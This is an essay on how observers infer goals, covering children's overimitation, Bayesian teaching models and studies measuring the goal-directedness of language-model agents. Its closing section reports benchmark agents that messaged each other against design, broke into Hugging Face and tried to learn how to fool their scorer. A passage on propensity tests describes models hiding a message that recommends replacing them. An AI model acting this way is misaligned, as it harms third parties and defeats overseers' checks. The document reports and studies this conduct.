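The chimpanzees' behaviour makes sense with both boxes. When they couldn't tell which steps mattered, an extra poke did little harm, while leaving out a necessary one could have lost them the food. But they didn't copy the demonstration closely. Most left the bolt in place and slipped the stick through a gap behind it, and since chimpanzees readily poke sticks into holes, they may have learned mainly where to poke. The comparison between species is also harder to interpret than the comparison between boxes, because the demonstrator was human and the chimpanzees worked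 for food while the children worked for stickers.

Later research supports the difference between the species. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* notes that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all drop steps they recognise as irrelevant. A 2023 review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, found that evidence of apes copying visibly useless steps was still lacking.

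### Told to leave out the silly steps

Children might copy useless steps because they think copying is the point of the game. In Horner and Whiten's pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought this. In the main experiment, she therefore left the room during each attempt, but the children still copied her.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour and tried much harder to discourage it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of ordinary containers, adding useless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which steps were necessary and which were silly, and praised correct answers. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent device, again with a useless step, and left each child alone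 to get the turtle out in any way they liked.

Another 62 children had the training but never saw the experimenter open the devices, and they rarely performed the useless steps. For children who had watched him, the odds of performing the useless step were about 5 times higher on one device, 22 times higher on another and 147 times higher on the third. Among those who had watched, the children best at spotting silly steps in the training copied the useless steps as often as the rest.

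Lyons and colleagues also tested the children when they thought the study was over. The experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. With two of the devices, the children copied the useless steps about as often as before. With the third, they copied less, but still performed the useless step four times as often as children who hadn't seen it done.

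Finally, the experimenter warned a new group of 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what was necessary. The warning did not reliably reduce copying. But each child used only one of two devices, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

Lyons and colleagues conclude that when children watch an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object, they automatically assume each deliberate step is necessary for the result. The efficiency principle supports much the same inference when children can't see how the steps produce the result. If the adult is efficient and knows how the device works, a step that looks useless must be doing something. The question is why children also draw this conclusion when they can see that the step does nothing.

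In the last experiment, the device had two halves, and the experimenter performed the useless step on one half before taking the turtle from the other. Children copied the useless step much more often when a connector joined the halves than when a gap separated them (p = 0.04). The gap should matter if children were thinking about causes, because they expect one object to affect another only by touching it, but not if they were copying out of curiosity or to join in with the adult. However, a child who cared about doing things properly might also have decided that a separate object was not part of the procedure, so the result is stronger evidence against indiscriminate copying than against social explanations in general.

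### Affiliation and norms

According to one social account, children copy to share an experience with the demonstrator or feel close to them. According to another, children copy because they take the steps to be the proper way to do the task. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that if the second account is right, a child will think everybody ought to perform the steps and that leaving one out is a mistake, even if the reward still comes out.

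The wish to feel close to the demonstrator can't be the only reason people copy useless steps. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As visitors approached, a researcher posing as one of them used some useless steps while getting a reward out of the box. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all of these steps, though they didn't know they were in an experiment and nobody had encouraged them. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied friendly and unfriendly demonstrators equally at first. They preferred the friendly ones only once they knew more than one way to do the task.

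Norms are harder to rule out because the zoo visitors may have thought they were seeing the proper way to use the exhibit. *The role of context in "overimitation"* (March, Rigby Dames and colleagues) cites several studies in which children copied more faithfully when the demonstrator presented an action as a convention. A belief that the step is causally necessary doesn't explain this. The experiments by Lyons and colleagues are evidence against the norm explanation, because children who wanted to do things properly had clear instructions to leave out the useless step.

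Familiar objects also help separate the accounts, because children already know how they work. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) found that 94 children aged five to eight still copied many useless steps, and that older children copied more of them. The older children copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, which suggests a social motive, but they also copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact. If eye contact marks an action as a lesson, as natural pedagogy proposes, they should have copied less without it. March and colleagues cite the study as evidence that young children copy actions more faithfully when they believe the actions are irrelevant, which would rule out a causal mistake in those cases.

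*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans Best Explained as the Result of an Evolved Conformist Bias?* notes that adults copy useless tool actions even more faithfully than preschool children do. If overimitation came only from a child's misunderstanding of how things work, it should decline as people learn more. That explanation is most convincing for young children with unfamiliar devices, and norms probably matter more for older children and adults.

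Overimitation also varies between societies. *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play* reports that researchers have found it in a wide range of cultural groups, although children don't readily copy useless steps from other children. Most of these groups had long been in close contact with Western societies, so Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, studied Aka hunter-gatherers and neighbouring Ngandu farmers in the Central African Republic. Aka children copied useless steps unusually rarely, and less than Aka adults did. Not all young children, then, copy them as readily as the children in Scotland did.

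### What a helpful teacher would leave out

How far an observer should trust a demonstrator depends on how likely that person would be to include a useless step. Suppose somebody turns a dial and pulls a lever, and a sticker comes out of a box. The observer knows that the lever is necessary but isn't sure about the dial. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dial is necessary after seeing both steps is

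$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

where $p$ is how probable the observer thought this was beforehand. The number $q$ compares two probabilities: that the demonstrator would show both steps if the dial were useless, and that they would do so if it were necessary.

Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, use a model of this kind. Someone who touches the controls without paying attention is equally likely to turn the dial whether or not it is needed, so $q = 1$. Someone who wants the sticker chooses at random among the sequences that work. If the dial is useless, pulling the lever alone works too, so $q = 0.5$. A good teacher avoids useless steps because they would mislead the learner, so the table assumes $q = 0.1$ for a teacher. The table also compares a dial on the same box with one on a separate box, which seems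 less likely to matter.

| Demonstrator | Dial on the same box ($p = 0.5$) | Dial on a separate box ($p = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| Not paying attention | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Wants the sticker | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Is teaching | 0.91 | 0.77 |

An agent who knew how the box worked and followed the efficiency principle perfectly would never turn a useless dial, so $q$ would be 0 and an observer who saw the dial turned could be certain that it was necessary. The model's sticker-seeker is less efficient, so teaching can make a difference.

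In an earlier study with the same task, children aged three to five behaved much as the model predicts. After a teaching demonstration, they copied the first step even when it was on a separate box, but they were less likely to do so when the adult was only getting a sticker. This helps explain why a gap stopped children from copying in the experiment by Lyons and colleagues. The experimenter had just done silly things throughout the training, so the children had less reason to think he would leave out useless steps.

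Tecwyn and colleagues got a different result with 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months. The toddlers copied the first step more often when it was on the same box, but it made no difference whether the adult was teaching, getting a sticker or looking at a clipboard. They seem to have considered what could plausibly work, but not why the adult included the step. If so, reasoning about teachers develops later than natural pedagogy suggests.

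Trust of this kind can't fully explain why children copy useless steps when the box is transparent. If a child can see that a step does nothing, $p$ should be very low. With $p = 0.01$, even a demonstration by the teacher in the table raises the probability that the step is necessary to only 0.09. A child who copies anyway must doubt what she sees or have another reason for copying.

### Steps or movements

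So far, "copying" has meant including a useless step, which a child can do without repeating the adult's exact movements. Gergely and Király, in *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation*, argue that children normally do this. In their view, a child who watches a demonstration adopts some steps as subgoals because they seem relevant, then achieves them in whatever way suits her. In a version of the head-touch task with a lamp that infants could pick up, 85% of those who copied the head action lifted the lamp to their heads, which the adult had never done.

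Lyons and colleagues found something similar in an experiment where one useless step was to rotate a basket. Some children saw the experimenter do this with a handle that made it needlessly hard. Of those who copied the step, 78% found an easier way to turn the basket, even though turning it served no purpose.

Both accounts therefore predict that children will copy the steps but vary the movements. They disagree about what the child thinks a step is for. Lyons and colleagues hold that she thinks the device won't open without it, while Gergely and Király hold that she needn't decide whether it has a hidden technical purpose or is just how people do it. The warning experiment favours Lyons and colleagues, because children asked to do only what was necessary could have left out a step they thought was merely relevant. The studies of familiar objects favour Gergely and Király, because those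 children had little reason to misunderstand how the objects worked.

Children sometimes copy the movement too. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator pushed the bolt out for some children and dragged it out for others, and the children nearly always used the method they had seen. Neither method was obviously better, so copying the demonstrator had no disadvantage.

Most experiments can't show how exactly children copy. In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out that researchers usually record only whether a child included a step, so a child who taps a box once gets the same score as one who taps it five times with a different grip. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration, which a yes-or-no score would also count as copying.

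### When the movement is the goal

A puzzle box produces a reward, which gives the observer an obvious starting goal, but a dancer's movements produce no such result. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, tested how adults interpret such movements. They showed 128 people a cartoon character called Tim who jumped, slid left and back, jumped again, and slid right and back.

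Twenty-six participants saw Tim move through a scene with coloured balls and boxes, where his movements put each ball into the box of its colour. All 26 said he meant to sort the balls. The other 102 saw him make the same movements in an empty scene, and 50 of them said he meant to make the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide". Of the people who gave only this kind of answer, 84% expected him to continue the same pattern. People who said he had a goal in his surroundings had no consistent expectation about the pattern.

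People might have described the movements because they had nothing better to say. Schachner and Carey therefore asked another group what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody answered that the movements were his secret, and most said they didn't know or there was no secret. In the same experiment, 30 people saw Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of them took the movements to be his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

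Schachner and Carey think people infer that a movement is its own goal only as a last resort, and they explain why with the same Bayesian reasoning as the maze model. Every movement fits the goal of making exactly that movement. There are so many of these goals that each has a very low prior probability, so an ordinary goal that explains the action will nearly always be more probable. The movement itself becomes the best candidate for the goal only when it looks deliberate and is a poor means to anything else.

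Their third experiment compared this with a rival proposal, the ritual stance. The psychologist Cristine Legare and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse had suggested that people attend to exact movements when an action leaves the world unchanged. Tim now held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. When he only hopped towards it, nobody took the hopping to be his goal. When he hopped towards it and back again, 10 of 30 people did. When he hopped towards it, away and towards it again, 12 of 30 did, even though he ended up closer to the box than when he started. Some people therefore took the hopping to be his goal when his route was inefficient, whether or not he finished where he began.

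Movement goals could also explain some overimitation, because a child may think that the demonstrator wanted both to tap the box and to get the reward. March and colleagues tested whether children copy a movement more when it seems to be a goal in itself. Thirty children aged two to five watched an adult perform actions in an odd way, such as hopping coins across a table. The children copied the odd manner in about three quarters of tasks where the action had no clear goal beyond the movement, but in fewer than half of those where it did, such as putting the coins in a box. In a second experiment, children also copied the manner more when the action reached a goal in an obviously wasteful way.

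These results fit the proposal, though the experimenter who gave the demonstrations also scored the children's responses. The proposal fits the experiments by Lyons and colleagues less well. Children tapped the separate half of the device less readily than the connected half, but if tapping were a goal in itself, they should have tapped both equally readily.

### Ritual

Ritual actions are often deliberate, repetitive and inefficient, but people can think that they achieve something. In *Adopting the ritual stance* (2015), Rohan Kapitány and Mark Nielsen showed adults films of somebody handling objects in an ordinary way or with ritual-like gestures. The adults rated the ritually handled objects as physically unchanged, but as more special and more desirable. They could credit the gestures with an effect without mistaking them for a physical cause or thinking that the person was moving only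 for the sake of moving.

Kapitány and Nielsen also proposed that opaque actions prompt exact copying because a ritual would become hard to recognise if everyone varied it. Gergely and Király disagree, but their experiments concern practical actions such as lighting a lamp. It is still unclear whether people copy rituals as flexibly as infants copy the head action.

Marin and colleagues note that few, if any, overimitation tasks lack both a product and a reward. As an example of what these tasks leave out, they describe Nahua children in Mexico helping to prepare bread for the Day of the Dead. An observer who judged only efficiency would infer that the children's goal is to make bread but miss the reason for the occasion, because welcoming the spirits of ancestors is not a visible result.

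### When efficiency gives no answer

The 102 people who watched Tim in an empty scene had no demonstrator to learn from and no outcome to explain. Fifty took the movements themselves as his goal, and 33 gave him a goal in his surroundings, often by imagining something that wasn't there, such as a fence he was trying to jump over. Only two said he had no intention. Adults seem very reluctant to conclude that a deliberate action has no goal, and would sooner invent a constraint or change what counts as a goal.

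Because the result is visible with the puzzle boxes, the observer can instead keep the reward as the goal and trust that the demonstrator had a reason for each step. This is sensible if the demonstrator probably knows the device and is acting intentionally. Children stop trusting a step when they have evidence that the demonstrator doesn't know the device or didn't intend the step. In a study by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out a useless step after the demonstrator said "Oops". When a movement shows no signs of intention, as when a machine pushes a sleeping Tim, the observer has no reason to look for a goal behind it.

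It is less clear what infants do. Those who saw a circle jump over nothing showed no preference in the test, as if they had attributed no goal. But Schachner and Carey point out that when infants in the classic experiments expect an agent to repeat its movement, researchers take this as evidence that the infants have *not* found a goal. In Gergely's experiment with the rectangle, infants who had seen it squeeze through a gap for no reason later looked longer when it took the easier detour. They may have thought its goal was to squeeze through gaps. To test this, one group of infants could watch an agent make odd movements by itself, while another group watched something else push the agent through the same movements. If only the first group expected the movements to continue, that would be evidence that infants, too, can take a movement as a goal.

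## A language-model agent in a grid world

The adults who watched the cartoon character Tim assumed that he could have a goal. Observers have less reason to assume this of a computer program, so AI researchers have tried to use a program's behaviour to measure how strongly it pursues a goal. They call this property goal-directedness, though they define it in different ways.

### How well a goal predicts the choices

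*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance. It defines a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict the system's choices by assuming it is optimising for that outcome.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. It can tell whether a piece of cheese lies to the left or the right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no idea of its goal would give each direction a probability of one half. An observer who thinks it wants the cheese can use the softmax rule from the maze model and choose the $\beta$ that fits best, which makes a move towards the cheese 80% likely. The mouse's score is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming the goal:

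$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln P_\beta(\text{move})\right] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of moves available, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the mouse actually does. Assuming the mouse has the goal gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

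A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They note that one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal region on a small grid without stepping off a cliff. When the researchers widened the region from one square to as many as four, an agent that always acted optimally scored lower. More behaviors would have reached the larger region, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. Infants seem to reason similarly when they don't attribute a goal to an agent that goes straight to the only object in sight.

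Researchers must also choose which outcomes to measure. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, just as any movement fits the goal of making that movement. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. Measuring it towards an effect of the text is more informative.

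### Whether a model uses its abilities

A mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low score even if it badly wanted the cheese. To separate ability from goal-directedness, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

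In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, while the tallest two average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures so poorly that its best effort would average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. If its towers had averaged 17 cm, it would have scored 1, even though the best possible towers average 17.5 cm.

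In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random errors changed their actions and irrelevant text interrupted them. The researchers tested each ability separately, then simulated how well a model would do if it fully used all of its abilities.

Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in the spring of 2025 did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

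The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more stable than performance on one task. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

Calling this a lack of goal-directedness assumes that the observer has correctly identified what the agent is minimising. An infant watching someone reach for an object can reasonably treat a longer path as more effort. A language model makes no physical effort, but its developers may have trained it to keep its output short and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If so, measuring each block once may be an efficient compromise between building a tall tower and keeping the output short, though an observer who considers only the tower's height would see it as slacking.

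### Walking the grid

The effort each route takes is easier to specify in a grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model whose internal workings researchers can examine. The model received a text map showing the walls, the open squares, its own position and the goal. At each step it chose to move up, down, left or right. The researchers instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so they were testing whether it pursued a goal they had given it, whereas the infants had to infer another agent's goal.

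The 300 grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model tried each grid ten times, and the researchers counted a move as optimal if it lay on a shortest path to the goal.

In the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in the largest. In open grids every move was optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were. The agent also made more mistakes when it was further from the goal.

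The model made more mistakes in grids where finding a path was harder. Limited ability is a simpler explanation for this than weaker pursuit of the goal, which these results do not show. The researchers could test this explanation by asking the model to trace the shortest path on a map without walking it one step at a time.

The same problem led them to abandon a version in which squares stayed hidden until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen. OpenAI's more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking didn't try to walk into walls, but it made the other two mistakes. Newer models may do better. A person who behaved this way would look lost, but we would still assume they were trying to get out. We can assume this because we know roughly what people find difficult. Language models can be good at programming and bad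 at mazes, so human abilities are a poor guide to whether a model isn't pursuing the goal or just can't reach it.

Arghal and colleagues also rotated and reflected the grids, swapped the start with the goal, and exchanged rows with columns. None of these changes lengthens the shortest path, and none significantly affected the model's performance. They conclude that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

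The comparison could miss some biases, however, because it uses only the model's average performance on the original and altered grids. If the original routes already ran in every direction, a model that was better at moving right would do better after some rotations and worse after others, leaving the average unchanged. Measuring how much its performance changed on each grid would be more informative.

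### A key with no door

The researchers then added a key to some grids. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch the key first. It reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. These runs can't show whether the agent also wanted the key for its own sake, because fetching the key was the efficient way to reach the goal.

Another version had no door. Removing it serves the same purpose as removing the barrier in the jumping-circle experiments. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

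An observer who saw one of the runs in which the agent fetched the key might reasonably conclude that it wanted both the key and the goal square. The detour makes little sense otherwise, and Baker and colleagues' model allows for a stop on the way to a final goal. But an observer who saw all of the runs would see the agent leave the key alone in 83% of them, which is strange if it wanted the key. On average, 97.2% of its moves in a run were optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up only about 2% of the total.

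The observer could instead keep the original goal and treat the detours as mistakes. The softmax rule allows for occasional mistakes but doesn't explain why three quarters of them led towards the key. Some would have done so by chance, but three quarters seems high, although the agent made few wrong moves in total. The most plausible reading is that the agent was pursuing the goal square and the key sometimes distracted it. Checking whether the agent's moves were efficient helps the observer notice the distraction, but doesn't explain why it happened.

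Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model may instead have taken the key to be relevant because its instructions explained at some length how keys open doors and that it must pick up a key before opening one. Infants similarly copied an unnecessary head action when an adult seemed to be teaching them. Researchers could test this by removing the passage about keys, or by keeping the rules but replacing the word "key" with a meaningless name.

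In a third version, the agent could choose between two equally short paths, one of which passed through a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would do so about half the time. Efficiency can't explain this difference, because neither path wasted any steps, but the agent might have favoured that path even without the key. The agent reached the goal slightly less often with the key than in a matching grid without it (71.4% against 75.5%). With only about 100 runs of each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

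### Looking inside the model

An agent that takes a wrong turn may be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to work out from these numbers what was in each square.

The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% in 11-by-11 grids. It was poor at finding walls, but its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids. A simpler linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares in the 11-by-11 grids, so the information was present but hard for a linear probe to read.

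The researchers then treated the decoded map as the agent's picture of the grid and calculated which moves would have been optimal if that map were accurate.

| Squares a side | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves in the real grid that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
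| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison. In an open area, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would be optimal even on a map with the goal in a random place.

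The decoded map also didn't predict the agent's moves better than the real grid did. The researchers got a better match when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives a move more chances to count as optimal.

Other probes recovered some of the agent's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Over the same step, accuracy in decoding the map fell from about 75% to 60%. The model's activations seem to carry more information about the next move and less about the whole grid after it reasons.

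The researchers tested whether the model was using the decoded information by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did, but this is a much less specific intervention. The information may be spread across layers, or the model may not use it where the probe found it.

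Even if the probe recovered a perfect map, it could show only that the model represents where the goal square is, not that the model is trying to get there. A model instructed to avoid that square would also need to represent its location.

### Missing cheese and black holes

Some critics doubt that researchers can measure goal-directedness objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, return to the mouse example and remove the cheese. Without it, no route is better than another, so they argue that an observer can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. They raise a similar problem with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

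MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 in both cases. If every move leads to an equally good outcome, the softmax rule gives every move the same probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so assuming the goal doesn't improve the prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of it. A hungry mouse that systematically searches an empty corridor may well be looking for cheese. To detect this, an observer would have to consider what the mouse expects to find, as with the man who goes to the fridge for milk that his flatmate has already finished.

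Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach might handle such cases better because it accounts for what an agent can do. But if nothing the agent does can improve on a random result, the formula's numerator and denominator are both 0, and the score is undefined. That is arguably better than a score of 0, since this situation can't provide evidence either way.

Goals that differ only in detail are harder to tell apart. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An observer can test some of these possibilities by changing the situation, such as by offering a different cheese, but there will always be further distinctions to test. This problem also arose in the cliff experiment. When the goal region was several squares wide, the agent went to the nearest part of it. Its behaviour therefore fitted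 very closely the goal of reaching those few squares, even though the researchers had designed it to value the whole region.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures treat an agent as if it were alone. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it to mislead the other. Calculating the best strategy exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows, which rules it out in many realistic settings. Observers may still be able to use approximations, as people do when they watch a chase.

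They are no more optimistic about looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Different networks can do the same task in different ways, so there may be no common sign of a goal. But this is a hard test, because a network's parts can be reordered without changing what it does. Arghal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying the activity of a single model as it worked.

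Another of their arguments applies even to a perfect probe. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its brain would then represent only yellow things, so whether its goal was cheese would depend partly on its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a particular description fits a system, not an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues can accept much of this, since they follow Dennett in judging a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. Researchers who describe the same system differently can still test whose description better predicts its behaviour in a new situation.

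### When the agent's picture of the world is hidden

Such predictions can fail even when the observer knows the goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an agent that acts rationally on an internal world model hidden from the observer.

Their example is a medical AI that aims to make patients healthy and chooses between two treatments, A and B.

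It has learned exactly what each treatment does for the patients it has seen, 40% of whom have a certain level of blood pressure. With treatment A, all patients in that group become healthy, while with treatment B only half do.

Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the treatments would affect the other 60% of patients at this blood pressure, so treatment A could make anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients healthy, and treatment B anywhere from 20% to 80%. One possible internal model predicts 80% for A and 20% for B, while another predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. Systems with these two models would have behaved identically so far, but would now choose different treatments in pursuit of the same goal.

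Past behaviour can still rule out some choices. If 95% of the original patients had had this blood pressure, the remaining 5% would be too few to make B look better than A. Observing the system in more varied situations also narrows down what it might do. But an observer who knows only that something about the patients will change, and not how, cannot rule out any choice.

The system may also have learned a slightly different goal, such as improving its own estimate of a patient's health. Suppose this estimate is favourable for at least 90% of the patients who are really healthy. In the original example, the system could expect A to do at most 40 percentage points worse than B. For the new goal, Bellot and colleagues calculate a limit of 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, past behaviour puts no limit on the difference.

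The useless key is a simple case of the same problem. An agent that fetches keys because they open doors and one that fetches them out of habit behave identically whenever there is a locked door. Infants who watch a circle jump over a barrier don't usually face this difficulty, because they can assume the circle's surroundings are as they appear.

### Newer models and more open tasks

Some recent studies test more capable models in less restricted settings. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) compares models playing a timed version of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini explicitly mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its written plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini mentioned it more often as it got closer to winning, and the paper treats this as a sign of goal-directedness.

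Explicitly mentioning the objective is weaker evidence of a goal than an efficient action, because a player can work towards winning without writing it down. Turns with an explicit mention gained more territories on average (5.2 against 4.1). But most of those mentions came from Gemini, so the comparison may mainly reflect differences between Gemini and the other models.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) instead varied the situation and measured how behaviour changed. They gave 23 language models opportunities to do things their users would disapprove of. In one scenario, an assistant that selects important messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. A model that hides the message to protect itself should do so more often when the message threatens it and when hiding the message would work.

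The researchers varied six strategic factors of this kind and six non-strategic ones, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text. Across more than 600,000 samples, the two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. The most influential factors included giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, and telling it not to act against people's wishes. Whether the action would achieve its intended result was not among them, although this should matter a great deal to an agent choosing efficient means to a goal.

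More capable models did not respond more to strategic factors overall, though some evidence suggested they were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that their division into strategic and non-strategic factors is a judgement call. They also had to adjust the scenarios to produce enough bad behaviour to study, which makes it harder to know how the models would behave elsewhere.

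In the grid, an observer can list all four moves and calculate the shortest path. An agent with access to a computer can write programs, send messages and combine tools in ways the observer hasn't considered. She may think an efficient action is pointless because she doesn't know what it makes possible, or think an action is necessary because she doesn't know of an easier alternative. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding in advance which action to look for and measuring when it becomes more common, but their method works only for actions researchers have already thought of.

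## The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It meant each agent to work alone and offline, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

At first the agents seemed to want the answers to the test, which Fortune (2026) reported in July they had been looking for in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI risks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by finding out how the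 automatic scorer worked.

### What the break-in could achieve

In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had got in. The instructions ruled out any other method. But in many tasks the weakness didn't give access to the flag, so the task was impossible. According to ExploitGym's developers, this was true of roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

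An agent that only wanted the flag had no need to attack Hugging Face. Within hours of their first messages, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and the attack began about two days later. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. If they were right, they needed a way to fool the scorer, so it made sense to find out how it worked.

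As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up any such check and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An observer who considered only the actual situation would see no reason for an agent that wanted to pass to break in anywhere. The investigators don't make the comparison, but the same problem arises when a man goes to the fridge for milk that his flatmate has finished.

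The agents may still have wanted solutions. A stolen flag wouldn't have satisfied the scorer they imagined, but a record of somebody exploiting the right weakness might have, because an agent could have repeated the steps. Looking for such a record would have made sense if the task was possible, but many agents were already confident that theirs wasn't. Records of earlier runs could also contain clues about the scoring. Downloading them was efficient whether the agents wanted solutions or those clues, so it is poor evidence of which they wanted.

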